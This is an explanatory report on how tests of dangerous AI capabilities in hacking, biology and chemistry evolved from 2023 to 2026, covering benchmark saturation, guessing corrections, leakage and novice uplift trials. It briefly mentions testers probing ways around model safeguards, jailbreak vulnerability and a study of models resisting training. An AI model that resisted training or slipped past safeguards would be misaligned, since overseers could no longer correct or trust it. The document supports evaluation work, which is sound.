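# How tests of dangerous AI capabilities moved from exam questions to long tasks measured against human experts, 2023 to 2026

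## What capability assessments are for and how they worked in 2023

A capability assessment is a structured attempt to find out what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. Since about 2023, developers, governments and independent groups have used them mainly to look for abilities that could cause severe harm. Most of this work concerns hacking and the areas of biology and chemistry where a model might help someone make a weapon. A growing share covers tasks that a model carries out by itself, including AI research.

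Capability tests exist because a developer cannot choose exactly what a model will be good at. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out that a company could end up with a model skilled in deception, hacking or weapons design without having sought any of those skills. The researchers, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, were concerned with harms on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They distinguished whether a model is able to cause such harm, which capability assessments address, from whether it is inclined to. As a rule of thumb, they proposed that a developer treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm once somebody misused it or its own goals went wrong.

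### Who runs the tests, and what follows from a result

Developers do much of the testing themselves, since they know the model best and have the fullest access to it. For GPT-4, released in March 2023, OpenAI also began recruiting outside specialists in August 2022. More than 50 took part, according to the *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the model. Their fields included chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI also gave early access to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit whose testing team later became the independent organisation METR.

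In November 2023 the British government added a public tester, the AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 (AISI under either name). The institute's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that it is not a regulator, does not aim to declare any system "safe", and leaves the release decision to the company. AISI also bought in outside expertise. The security firm Trail of Bits broke a cyberattack down into stages and small tasks for it, and Faculty AI tried out ways around models' safeguards. The trade body techUK (2024) named Pattern Labs, FutureHouse and Fuzzy Labs among more than 20 partners helping to build the tests.

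A test result matters only if somebody has decided beforehand what to do about it. Shevlane and colleagues set out the options: delay or stop a training run, hold back a release, release the model under tighter restrictions, or guard its files more closely. In September 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, turned this into a written rule. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) defined capability thresholds, levels of ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Under the threshold for autonomy, if a model's overall success rate on a list of tasks reached 50%, Anthropic would conclude that it showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. The company would then have to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft by non-state attackers and put in place strong measures against misuse. It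 promised to pause training or delay the release if it was not ready to do so. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The May 2025 version, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), stated the commitment more generally, promising that Anthropic would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable.

### The rule-out argument

The models of 2023 mostly came out of these tests looking too weak to be dangerous, and their developers released them on that basis. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, observed that developers were largely relying on this kind of reasoning, whether or not they spelled it out. Spelled out, it runs as follows:

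1. A model above the capability threshold would pass this test.
2. This model had a fair chance to pass.
3. It failed.
4. Therefore it is below the threshold.

*Safety Cases* (2024), a report on how developers might justify releasing advanced systems, illustrates the idea with a robber and a diamond. If the robber is an infant who cannot yet walk, the diamond is safe even with no lock on the door. The logic is sound, so only the premises can be doubted, and in practice the doubts are about the first two.

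Testers cannot safely test the harm itself, for example by having a model help build a real pathogen, so they substitute a safer proxy task that must be no harder than the real one. Goemans and colleagues describe how to choose such tasks for hacking. Testers pick the least demanding route to serious harm, for instance a model helping a technical person without security expertise attack critical infrastructure as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice could. They break that route into tasks that a model can attempt, such as finding a flaw and then exploiting it. If the model fails at these tasks, more ambitious attacks are presumably beyond it too. This inference assumes that the tasks resemble the real work and that the testers thought of the routes an attacker would take. Goemans and colleagues treat each assumption as a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

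Giving a model a fair chance is harder, because it may have an ability that its testers fail to bring out. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been around for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) describes how two weeks of work on the software around one leading model raised its success rate in hacking by nearly 10 percentage points, with no change to the model itself.

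Testers therefore try to improve the model's performance with better prompts, better tools or fine-tuning (a short extra round of training on the task). Anthropic's 2023 policy partly defined how far this effort should go, counting a model as over the threshold if extra work costing less than 1% of its training could take it there. Early practice often fell short of such a standard. ARC concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet able to replicate itself, but OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would need to test and fine-tune the final version of the model before it could reach a reliable judgement. *Safety Cases* recommends a margin of safety, in which testers also try the model on easier versions of the dangerous task and rely on its failure only if it falls far short.

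A pass does not show that a model is dangerous, because the test is designed to be easier than causing the harm, and many harmless models may pass it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones would pass. A failure then divides the odds that a model is dangerous by 18, since 5% of dangerous models fail against 90% of harmless ones. If models improve until 90% of the harmless ones pass too, a failure only halves the odds. Testers would then usually learn very little, because nearly every model would pass, and a pass would raise the odds by only about 6%.

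A developer can therefore use a test to argue that a model lacks a dangerous ability only if the model fails it. A test is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them or shows the limits of what they might be able to do. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions designed to resist a web search, appeared in 2023, and models reached human-level scores on it within a year, according to Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*. The same article points out that saturation leaves the developer without proof that a model is harmless, though it does not show that the model is dangerous. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would eventually have to argue instead that their models' dangerous abilities would not lead to unacceptable harm, and by 2026 developers of the leading models had to do so in some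 areas.

### Knowledge, skill and harm

Knowing how to grow a virus, growing it in a laboratory and causing an outbreak are different things. In 2023 testers mostly measured something close to the first. They often used a hazard-knowledge proxy, a set of questions about knowledge that would precede misuse, instead of testing misuse itself. *Safety Cases* gives the example of a model that correctly answers more than half of a set of questions about bioweapon development. A low score on such a set supports a rule-out argument if an attacker would need the model to have that knowledge, but a high score is only weak evidence that anybody could act on the answers.

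In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, Carter Musheno pictures a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor, and the rungs are expertise, money, materials, equipment and access. A model can supply some of these, and which ones matter depends on what the actor already has. The same model may therefore change little for a novice and a good deal for a well-equipped laboratory.

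Two results that Musheno cites show how much findings can differ between one kind of test and another. In one study, non-experts using a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In a separate trial, 153 people did the physical work in a laboratory, and access to AI made no significant difference to whether they completed its several stages. A trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and the models dated from mid-2025. Still, anyone who had seen only the protocol study could easily have overestimated how much AI helped with the physical work.

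### The toolkit of 2023

In its February 2024 account, AISI listed four techniques: automated question sets; red-teaming, in which specialists probe a model by hand; agent tests; and uplift trials, which compare people who have a model with people who do not. The question sets came first. AISI described them as a broad but shallow way to decide where specialists should investigate further.

A question set of this kind is a static benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers that a computer can score. For example, AISI put 101 microbiology questions to models released between 2021 and 2023 and saw accuracy rise from about 5% to 60%. For hacking, the usual equivalent was the capture-the-flag challenge, or CTF, a puzzle solved by finding a hidden string of text. The model might have to break into a practice computer and read the string from a locked file, and a program can score the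 attempt by checking the string.

A CTF needs an agent, which is a model that works through many steps using tools such as a command line or a browser. An agent told to set up a Bitcoin wallet, for example, looks for the software, installs it and deals with the error messages. The software that lets a model work this way is called a scaffold. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), an early METR report, describes a simple one. The scaffold sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions. The model writes some reasoning and then its next action, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The scaffold executes the command on a virtual machine, adds the result to the text so far, and sends it all back to the model. A run is one attempt by one model at one task, and it ends when the agent returns an answer or gets stuck,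 for instance in a loop. Kinniment and colleagues reported on 48 runs, from four agents and twelve tasks. They warned that such results apply to the agents they had built and "do not upper-bound the risk from a particular model", since a better scaffold or some fine-tuning could turn the same model into a more capable agent.

Early assessments often lacked an expert baseline, a measurement of how well qualified people perform the same tasks. AISI later found that specialists, mostly with doctorates, scored 38% on its open-ended biology questions. A model that scores 50% therefore outperforms the experts, though its score would look mediocre without the baseline. When Trail of Bits assessed in 2023 whether models could help a novice attacker, it based its findings on the judgement of security experts and did not measure how people performed without a model.

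Automated tests had practical advantages. Companies wanted answers before a release date, and *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that automated tests take a few days, while full expert red-teaming and uplift trials can take several weeks. Automated tests are also easy to repeat, and OpenAI built its own to compare successive versions of GPT-4 during training. Questions on background science are safer to publish than a demonstration of weapon-making, although Shevlane and colleagues cautioned that even a question set could be used to train a more dangerous model. They also worried that published questions would leak into ordinary training data and inflate later scores. AISI kept the details of its methods confidential.

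The tests worked mainly because they were hard enough for the models of the time. In late 2023 the best models completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks, and fewer than 5% of the software tasks that would take a skilled person at least an hour. With scores this low, even a fairly crude test could support ruling out a dangerous capability, and flaws in its design did not matter much.

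### What testers changed

As scores rose, testers lengthened the tasks and began to measure difficulty by the time a human expert would need. By mid-2025 the best models were completing over 40% of hour-long software tasks. Testers also began comparing models with working professionals. AISI now grades its hacking tasks by the experience a person would need, from novice to specialist with ten or more years of experience. In biology and chemistry, testers moved from textbook knowledge towards practical troubleshooting, with questions that asked why an experiment had failed and included photographs of the petri dish.

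Finally, testers changed the targets. Some replaced single puzzles with cyber ranges, practice networks in which an attack needs many linked steps. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had become the second model to complete one of its multi-step attack simulations from start to finish. Others turned to software that people use. In a competition run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the research arm of the US military, AI systems found 18 real, previously unknown vulnerabilities.

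## Judging when a question-and-answer test has stopped being informative

Testers kept using question sets long after they had begun to add harder methods. For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (*Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, 2025) reviewed the biological-risk tests that developers reported for their latest models. Automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Ho and Berg also found that models had saturated most of the public sets. The top score alone is not enough to judge whether a particular set is saturated.

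### What the questions stood for

One of the question sets that developers used most was the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which tests knowledge related to hazards in biology, hacking and chemistry. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 4,157 four-option questions that cost more than $200,000 to develop. The public release has 3,668, according to *Exploration Hacking* (2026), a paper on whether models can learn to resist training. Of these, 1,273 concern biology and 408 chemistry, which leaves 1,987 for hacking.

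Academics and consultants wrote WMDP by first setting out the stages of an attack in each field and what an attacker would need to know at each one. They could not publish that knowledge, so they wrote questions about things close to it, such as the research that leads up to it or a single component. A hacking question might ask what a short piece of code does. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and in biology and chemistry two more looked for anything too sensitive to publish.

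Li and colleagues had removed 122 biology questions as too sensitive, and they used these privately to check whether the public ones were a fair substitute. Two open models scored about the same on both sets, before and after the researchers trained them to lose the relevant knowledge, a technique called unlearning that WMDP was also meant to support. The result suggests, though from only two models, that scores on the public questions track scores on the sensitive ones. Li and colleagues acknowledged that a model might score well and still be unable to combine its facts into a working sequence of steps.

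LAB-Bench, which the research organisation FutureHouse published in the same year, was closer to laboratory work. A model had to find a result in the scientific literature, read a figure, work with a DNA sequence or spot the mistake in laboratory instructions. FutureHouse wanted to know how useful a model would be to a biologist, and AI developers borrowed parts of the test for their risk assessments. In *LABBench2*, Laurent, Bou and colleagues (2026) recall the compromises they accepted in the first test. They used multiple-choice answers to make grading easy, and they put figures and DNA sequences in the prompt, although a working biologist would have had to find them.

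### Correcting for guesses

A model that knows nothing will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right. Suppose that a model knows a share *k* of the answers and picks at random on the rest. Its expected score *s* is then

*s* = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*)

which rearranges to

*k* = (*s* − 0.25) / 0.75.

A score of 70% therefore implies that the model knows about 60% of the answers, because (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.60. The table gives the WMDP scores Li and colleagues reported for three models, with the corrected figures in brackets. Anyone could download Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B.

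| Model | Biology | Hacking | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 65.5% (54%) | 42.9% (24%) | 44.2% (26%) |
| Yi-34B | 76.3% (68%) | 45.8% (28%) | 54.4% (39%) |
| GPT-4 | 81.6% (75%) | 51.8% (36%) | 59.7% (46%) |

GPT-4 answered just over half the hacking questions correctly but probably knew only about a third of the answers, so that part of the test left plenty of room for higher scores. The biology part left much less, even at release. By June 2025, Ho and Berg judged that leading models had largely saturated both WMDP and LAB-Bench.

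The correction assumes that a model guesses at random when it lacks the answer, which is wrong on WMDP. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) hid the biology questions from three models and showed them only the four options. The models scored 55%, 51% and 50%, about twice the 25% expected from random guessing. All three chose the right option for the same 405 questions, or 32% of the set. If their correct answers had been unrelated, the overlap would have been about 14%, so those options must have contained clues to the answer. In some of the paper's examples, the right option is the longest.

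If the true floor is 50%, a score of 70% implies that the model knows only 40% of the answers, since (0.70 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.40. This correction is probably too large, because a model that knows some biology can recognise a true statement without seeing the question. The real figure is probably between 40% and 60%, so the score is a less precise measure of knowledge than it appears.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried removing the 405 questions. A small model of their own scored 52.8% on the full biology set and 43.2% on the remaining 868 questions. With the ordinary correction for guessing, its estimated knowledge falls from 37% to 24%. Some of that fall may reflect the loss of easy questions.

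### Faulty questions and expert scores

The highest score a model can earn by answering correctly is usually below 100%, because some answers in the key are wrong or disputable. If the key is wrong on 5% of the questions, a model that knew everything would score about 95%, and the difference between 94% and 95% would mean very little. A model that scored 99% would most likely have seen the key, since it would have to reproduce most of the key's mistakes.

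A well-informed model could easily be marked wrong on, for example, a WMDP question that O'Brien and colleagues reproduce about why historians find it hard to tell natural epidemics from deliberate attacks. Two of the options give sensible reasons and a third accepts both, but the answer key allows only one of the first two. To check for this problem, specialists can review the questions that all the best models get "wrong" and count how many of the models' answers they would defend.

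Expert scores are another kind of reference point. In May 2024, AISI (2024) reported testing five models on more than 600 private, expert-written questions in chemistry and biology. According to Data Phoenix's *AISI finds leading LLMs are still vulnerable to jailbreaking*, three of the models performed about as well as human experts, who had web search and up to an hour.

The UK AI Security Institute's later results come from two private sets of open-ended questions, one in biology and one in chemistry, each with more than 280 questions. They cover general knowledge, experiment design, laboratory techniques and the output of computational tools. Human experts scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Relative to the biology experts' score, models scored about 40% lower in 2022, first scored higher in early 2024, and scored up to 60% higher by 2025. The best biology result was therefore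 about 61% of the available marks (0.38 × 1.6).

That leaves nearly two-fifths of the marks still to gain, and the test can still show which of two models knows more. But in early 2024 it stopped being useful in a rule-out argument, because nobody could still claim that the models knew less than a specialist. A question set can therefore stop supporting a safety claim long before models answer every question correctly.

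The same thing has happened with a much harder set of questions. In April 2026, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 on 96 open-ended questions about knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. The model scored 53%, but still beat every expert who had taken the test except one, who had answered only two questions.

### Looking for leaked answers

WMDP has been public since March 2024, so its questions may be in newer models' training data. A milder form of leakage existed from the start, because Li and colleagues took many of the biology questions from open-access papers that were probably already in the training data. A model that had memorised a sentence from one of those papers could score as well as one that understood the subject. This matters less in a proxy for hazardous knowledge than it would in a reasoning test, because a memorised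 fact can still be useful to an attacker, though a memorised answer key is not.

Testers can separate the two by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty and keeping them private. If a model does much better on the public questions, it has probably seen them. AISI compared results on public and private hacking puzzles in 2024 and found them similar, which made leaked solutions an unlikely explanation. Li and colleagues suggested taking questions from papers published after a model's training data ends, although testers would have to keep replacing them.

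Training cutoff dates can also help distinguish leaked questions from flawed answer options. O'Brien and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 as one of their three models because its training data reportedly ended in December 2023, before WMDP came out. It scored highest of the three when shown only the answer options. Leakage can hardly explain that result, so the problem must be how the options were written.

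### Taking the options away

Removing the answer options is the most direct way to find out how much they contribute to scores. If the models rank in the same order on open-ended versions of the questions, the multiple-choice test ranked their knowledge correctly, even if its scores were too high. If the order changes, some models were gaining more than others from the multiple-choice format.

O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 of WMDP's biology questions from a version in which models did not see the options together, because a question such as "which of the following is best?" makes no sense without them. Small reversals in rank can also be due to chance. Their study included two models trained on data filtered to remove riskier biology, one with a strict filter and the other with a milder one. The strictly filtered model scored lower on the full set (39.9% against 41.2%) but higher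 on the 868 questions without shortcuts (34.7% against 33.9%). With this many questions, chance alone can move a score by a point or two, so neither difference is large enough to rank the two models.

LABBench2, the successor to LAB-Bench, suggests that an easy format can hide models' weaknesses. It has more than 1,900 tasks, many of them open-ended, and models often have to find the right paper or file themselves. Leading models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the original. Laurent and colleagues changed the questions, the answer format and the search demands together, so it is unclear how much of the drop came from removing the multiple-choice options. They did test the effect of search separately. Models read figures, and especially tables, well when given them directly, but did considerably worse when they had to find the paper first. Much of LAB-Bench's saturation therefore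 reflected the easier task of reading material that models were given.

AISI moved to open-ended questions because they give a fuller picture of what a model can do. These are harder to mark because many different answers may be right and a computer has to score hundreds of them. For each question, AISI writes guidance describing what a correct answer must contain. It then has people or AI systems attempt the questions, and revises the questions and guidance together, usually over two or three rounds. An open-ended test can still contain faulty questions, and the grader can introduce further errors.

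Even a question set with a very high average score may contain some questions worth keeping. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2026) used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of right and wrong answers. In the simplest version of the method, a question is most informative when the model has an even chance of getting it right. A question the model would answer correctly 98% of the time provides about a thirteenth as much information. The researchers found that many biology tasks had become uninformative, but a harder group still separated the models, and recent progress was concentrated in that group. Testers can drop the easy questions and keep the harder ones, but having fewer questions makes the score less precise. On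 100 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

### Whether a saturated test is still worth running

A knowledge test that is no longer informative about the best models could still screen out weaker ones with little effort. Li and colleagues proposed a similar use for WMDP, in which only models above a chosen score would go on to fuller testing, for instance by biosecurity specialists.

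The set can still distinguish between some small models. O'Brien and colleagues used it to show that filtering the training data had largely kept their models from learning risky biology. On the questions that can't be answered with shortcuts, the filtered models scored about 34% and the unfiltered one 43%, where random guessing would give 25%. But Zephyr-7B, a model of similar size, had already scored 65.5% on the full biology set in 2024. A pass mark low enough to be safe would send most current models on to the expensive tests anyway, so screening with the set would save little.

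A low score can also be misleading, because some models refuse to answer questions on dangerous topics and automated grading may mark each refusal as a wrong answer. On SecureBio's test of rare expert knowledge, GPT-5.2 Pro refused about 16% of the questions and scored 63% on the rest. Counting the refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 53%, level with GPT-5.5. On SecureBio's test about dangerous pathogens, Anthropic's Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions, which leaves too few answers to judge the model.

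A model that lacks dangerous knowledge may also be able to look it up. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use the missing knowledge when it appeared in the prompt, as it would with a search tool. Li and colleagues used unlearning to remove hacking knowledge from a model, but further training on hacking texts restored its score. A screen that allowed for all this would have to remove refusals, switch on search and, for models that anyone can download, include some retraining. It would still cost less than a laboratory trial, but it would take more than running a few thousand questions overnight.

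Sceptics object more broadly that a lack of knowledge was never what stopped people from building biological weapons. They point to manual skill, which people acquire by practice, and to well-equipped laboratories, which are expensive and hard to obtain unnoticed. No question set tests for either. Li and colleagues replied that automation and outsourced laboratory services may make equipment less of an obstacle, and that some kinds of knowledge help people work around a shortage of equipment. Ho and Berg accept that the existing tests leave the sceptics' main points unanswered, though they suspect that some sceptics overrate the importance of manual skill.

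Even if the sceptics are right, a low score could still be reassuring about an attacker who lacks the knowledge being tested. It offers little reassurance about an attacker who already has that knowledge and wants the model for something else, such as operating specialist software.

Some evidence suggests that a lack of knowledge does hold novices back, at least on tasks done at a computer rather than in a laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that do well on biology benchmarks also help untrained people. According to Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and two universities, novices with a model consistently outperformed those with only the internet, and on several benchmarks they beat trained experts. AISI concluded that testing domain knowledge alone is not enough to measure how helpful a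 model is to a scientist, and began asking models for full laboratory instructions.

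## Testing laboratory skill: protocols, troubleshooting and trials with novices

Much of what biologists know is not in textbooks. They learn at the bench what healthy cells look like, which step of a method tends to fail and what to try when it does. This tacit knowledge includes the manual skill that sceptics consider a main obstacle to making a pathogen. By 2025 testers also had a practical reason to study tacit knowledge, because questions about it still separated stronger models from weaker ones. Ho and Berg compared three benchmarks that year and found that all but the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in the laboratory, were largely saturated.

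Testers have asked models to write instructions for an experiment, work out why an experiment failed, and prepare DNA designs using databases and software. A model can do all of this without a laboratory. Finding out whether people do better laboratory work with a model's help requires a trial with volunteers, and such trials are rare.

### Writing the instructions

The UK AI Security Institute asks a model for a detailed protocol for a biology procedure that has both peaceful and harmful uses, then scores the protocol's feasibility on a 10-point scale. A score below five means the protocol lacks at least one component that the experiment needs to work. Five is therefore in effect the pass mark, and a protocol that omits one essential component fails even if the rest is correct.

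Specialists could not read every protocol from every model, so AISI uses AI models to grade them. RAND's *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, which dates from the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, found in preliminary work that an automated grader matched human experts when both used the same marking scheme. But a grader and an expert can agree about a protocol and both be wrong, since neither has tried it. AISI therefore tested selected protocols in a real laboratory and found that they were feasible. This gives some assurance that a high score indicates a workable protocol. Low-scoring protocols would also need to be tried to show that the graders are not failing instructions that would work.

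Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024. According to AISI, they now take seconds to write a protocol that would take a human expert several hours, and they can adjust the level of detail to the reader.

Results are less impressive under a stricter marking scheme. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it tested in spring 2026, Anthropic describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a difficult virus. Anthropic scored the protocols out of 96 points and also checked them for 18 critical failures, each of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used the older Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol, and the best attempt had two critical failures.

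Anthropic had decided to treat an average of fewer than 1.8 failed checks out of 18, or a tenth, as notable. Even at that threshold, most protocols would be unusable. If a protocol had an independent 90% chance of passing each check, it would pass all 18 only about 15% of the time (0.9^18).

The models AISI tested were passing in 2024, while trained biologists using a much stronger model were failing in 2026, most likely because the procedures differed in difficulty and the marking schemes in strictness. Models can therefore write feasible protocols for some procedures but not others. The groups in Anthropic's trial were also small. People using Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than people using its successor, though they could spread their 16 hours over four days and the later groups had three.

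### Troubleshooting from text and photographs

Someone following a protocol also needs to be able to tell what went wrong if it fails. AISI's biology and chemistry question sets test this with troubleshooting questions, which describe a problem with an experiment and ask for advice. Experts scored 44% on the biology questions and 38% on the chemistry questions. A model first beat the experts in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every leading model that AISI tested did so. The best model's score was almost 90% higher than the experts' 44% in biology, or a little above 80%.

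That is closer to full marks than models had come on AISI's general biology questions, where the best result was about 61%, even though troubleshooting was supposed to be the harder test. One possible reason is that someone has already done part of the troubleshooting before the model sees a written question. They have noticed the fault, decided which details matter and described them, and a beginner may be unable to do any of that.

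Photographs remove some of this help. AISI wrote questions that imitate a novice asking for advice, with a picture of a petri dish, possible contamination or an instrument display. On three such tasks, experts scored 42%, 48% and 64%. For a long time, models gave far worse advice than a doctoral student in a relevant laboratory could. They first outperformed the experts in mid-2025, about a year later than on the text questions.

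Developers have built similar tests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 Instant lists four biology and chemistry tests, all about troubleshooting or tacit knowledge. One uses images of virology problems. In another, TroubleshootingBench, models must find and fix real errors in expert-written protocols that rely on tacit knowledge. Anthropic's scores on questions about molecular biology protocols were still changing slightly in September 2026, rising from 67% to 70% in troubleshooting and falling from 80% to 77% in understanding, according to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card for those models.

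### Two tests of work with viruses

Several developers also use two tests from SecureBio. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) covers practical work with viruses, and many of its questions include images. SecureBio chose methods that could be misused but left out openly hazardous material. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) is more directly relevant to the threat, with text-only questions about laboratory work with pathogens that an expert panel considered especially worrying, including certain influenza viruses, coronaviruses and poxviruses. The HPCT is one of the tests that SecureBio keeps private, according to its *2025 in Review*.

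Each question in both tests lists four to ten statements, and the model must select all the true ones. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives results for the company's own model and 12 other open models, a model earns credit only if its selection matches the key exactly. Random guessing therefore succeeds only one time in 16 with four statements and about one time in 1,000 with ten.

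The same rule makes everyone's scores look low. If a question has seven statements and an expert judges each one correctly 80% of the time, the expert will get all seven right only about 21% of the time (0.8⁷), which is close to experts' actual score on the VCT. Someone who judges about 92% of the statements correctly would score about 56%, close to the best models. The models' lead is real, but an expert score of 22% does not mean that virologists know only about a fifth of their field.

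| Who took the test | VCT | HPCT | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with the internet only | 5% | 10% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Experts without AI | 22% | 31% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Novices with models from 2025 | 28% | 41% | Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52% | 65% | SecureBio |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57% | not given | Anthropic |
| Best of 13 open models | 56% (text questions only) | 61% | Reflection AI |

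Small differences between the rows mean little, because the organisations used different versions of the tests and Anthropic reports the best score from several versions of its model. The models' lead over the experts is much too large for these differences in method to explain. GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who had taken either test, and all 13 open models beat the expert reference on the HPCT. Anthropic had planned to treat a VCT score as notable if it reached the experts' average, and Mythos Preview scored more than two and a half times that average.

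Like AISI's biology questions, both tests can still rank the models but can no longer support a rule-out argument. Reflection AI cautions that its VCT results do not show whether a model would succeed in a laboratory or improve anyone's work there.

### Designing with databases and software

Some laboratory work takes place entirely on a computer, so a tester can ask an agent for the finished product. AISI asked agents to design plasmids, rings of DNA that biologists use for genetic engineering and other purposes. The agent had to identify the right DNA sequences, fetch them from online databases, put them together in order and save the result as a text file. AISI supplied the database references in an easier version of the task, but in a harder one it described the aim and left the agent to work out which sequences it needed and where to find them.

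By 2025 agents could retrieve sequences even in the harder version, but they struggled to produce a whole plasmid, for example joining the sequences in the wrong order. AISI still expected agents to cut the time needed from weeks to days, mainly because people take so long to search for sequences and use specialist software.

Since then models have managed some complete designs. Reflection AI ran a SecureBio task in which an agent splits a DNA sequence into pieces from which a laboratory should be able to rebuild it. Software checks the design, and an attempt passes only if it meets all four requirements. Three of the 13 open models passed on every attempt, and 11 solved each of the ten sequences at least once in three tries. The test is small, and Reflection AI notes that passing the software's checks does not prove a laboratory could assemble the pieces.

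Anthropic's results are also mixed. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 threshold that Anthropic considered notable. In a third task, its designs had to assemble correctly and evade the screening that DNA suppliers run on orders. The model could do either but not both reliably. In SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, models did best, and beat human experts, on well-documented work that consisted mostly of writing code. They were closer to the experts' level on work that called for biological creativity.

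### What novices gain at a computer

These tests measure what a model can do when a tester asks the question well, which a novice may not do. In AISI's protocol study, non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of success (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. If 5% of the internet group had succeeded, odds 4.7 times as high would mean a success rate of about 20% in the other group. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, the other group's rate would be about 54%. Both gains are large, and even the low end of the interval implies substantial help with the writing.

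Zhang and colleagues found a similar effect across eight sets of biology tasks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Access to models multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16, and typical accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%. Novices with models outscored the experts on the HPCT and the VCT, as the table shows, but they often did worse than the models alone. On SecureBio's test of general molecular biology, the best model scored 49% by itself, while novices with models scored 25%. The novices evidently missed some of the help available, because they asked for too little or overruled good answers.

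The models made no clear difference on one task, for which the researchers had given everyone the published paper describing the method. Novices without a model scored 58%, and those with one scored 53%. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models didn't help because participants who had the paper only needed to read it, not search for the method. An accidental omission from the instructions and some refusals by models make the result harder to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of the benefit on the other tasks came from help with finding and assembling information, and it would shrink for anyone who already had a good source.

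### A trial in a real laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site ran the 153-person laboratory trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Both groups worked in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

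The work consisted of five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants received the goal of each task but no instructions, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from. The main measure, which the researchers had registered in advance, was the share of participants who completed all three central tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus).

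Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain (P = 0.759). The groups also did not differ significantly on any single task in the full analysis. Cell culture came closest to a significant difference, with 68.8% succeeding with models and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap in cell culture was wider and statistically significant (79.7% against 62.5%).

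So few people completed the central tasks that the trial was unlikely to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group would complete them. At the observed rates, they estimate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion.

Models probably helped less at the bench than AISI's central estimate of their help with writing protocols, though the trial doesn't rule out some help. In AISI's study, models multiplied the odds of success at writing a protocol by 4.7. The same effect in this trial would have raised the share of people who finished from the internet group's 6.6% to about 25% in the model group, or 19 people instead of four. The trial's 95% interval stops at about 17%. An effect at the bottom of AISI's range, 2.8 times the odds, would give about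 16%, just inside that interval.

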